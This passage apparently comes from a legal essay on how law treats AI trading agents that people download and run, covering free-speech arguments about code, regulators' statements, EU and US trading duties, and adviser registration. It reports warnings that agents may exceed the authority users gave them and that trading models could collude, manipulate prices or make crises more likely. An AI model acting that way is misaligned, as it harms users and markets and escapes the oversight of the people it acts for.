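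Langvardt, a law professor, goes further and calls the crypto industry's free-speech arguments "weak to frivolous". Given the rulings that protect source code, that is too dismissive of the argument for a developer who publishes code for others to study. But it is probably right about a ready-to-run agent if the government regulates what the agent does and leaves people free to discuss how it works.

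### What regulators have said about AI trading

Financial regulators have mostly told firms that existing rules still apply when they use AI, as the CFTC's staff did in December 2024. In June 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew a proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to address conflicts of interest in the predictive software they use with customers. In a December 2025 report, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned its members that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and take steps that are hard to trace afterward.

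In April 2025 the Bank of England's financial stability committee warned that trading models could learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely. It also warned that models might collude or manipulate prices without any person intending it. The American tests for manipulation are poorly suited to such cases because they depend on what a person intended.

Most of the detailed duties don't apply to someone who runs a downloaded agent at home. EU investment firms that trade by algorithm must test their software, limit its orders and be able to stop it. People who trade only their own money generally don't need authorization as a firm, so these duties don't apply to them unless they use high-frequency techniques or connect directly to an exchange. In the United States, brokers with access to an exchange must screen customers' orders automatically. This screening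 covers a private user's agent, but it exists mainly to protect the broker and the market from oversized or mistaken orders.

On a decentralized exchange, the user may have no broker. The bans on fraud and manipulation still apply, but an authority can usually enforce them only after the trade, and only if it can find the person behind the account. The lack of loss limits outside the model, which Wang and Saxena found in published trading agents, is more serious here because no firm is required to add them.

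Publishers who charge nothing also avoid most financial regulation. American law defines investment advisers and commodity trading advisors as people who are paid for their advice or profit from it. A developer who sells subscriptions to the agent's signals, or takes a share of users' gains, is more likely to have to register, as the sellers of Recurrence had to.
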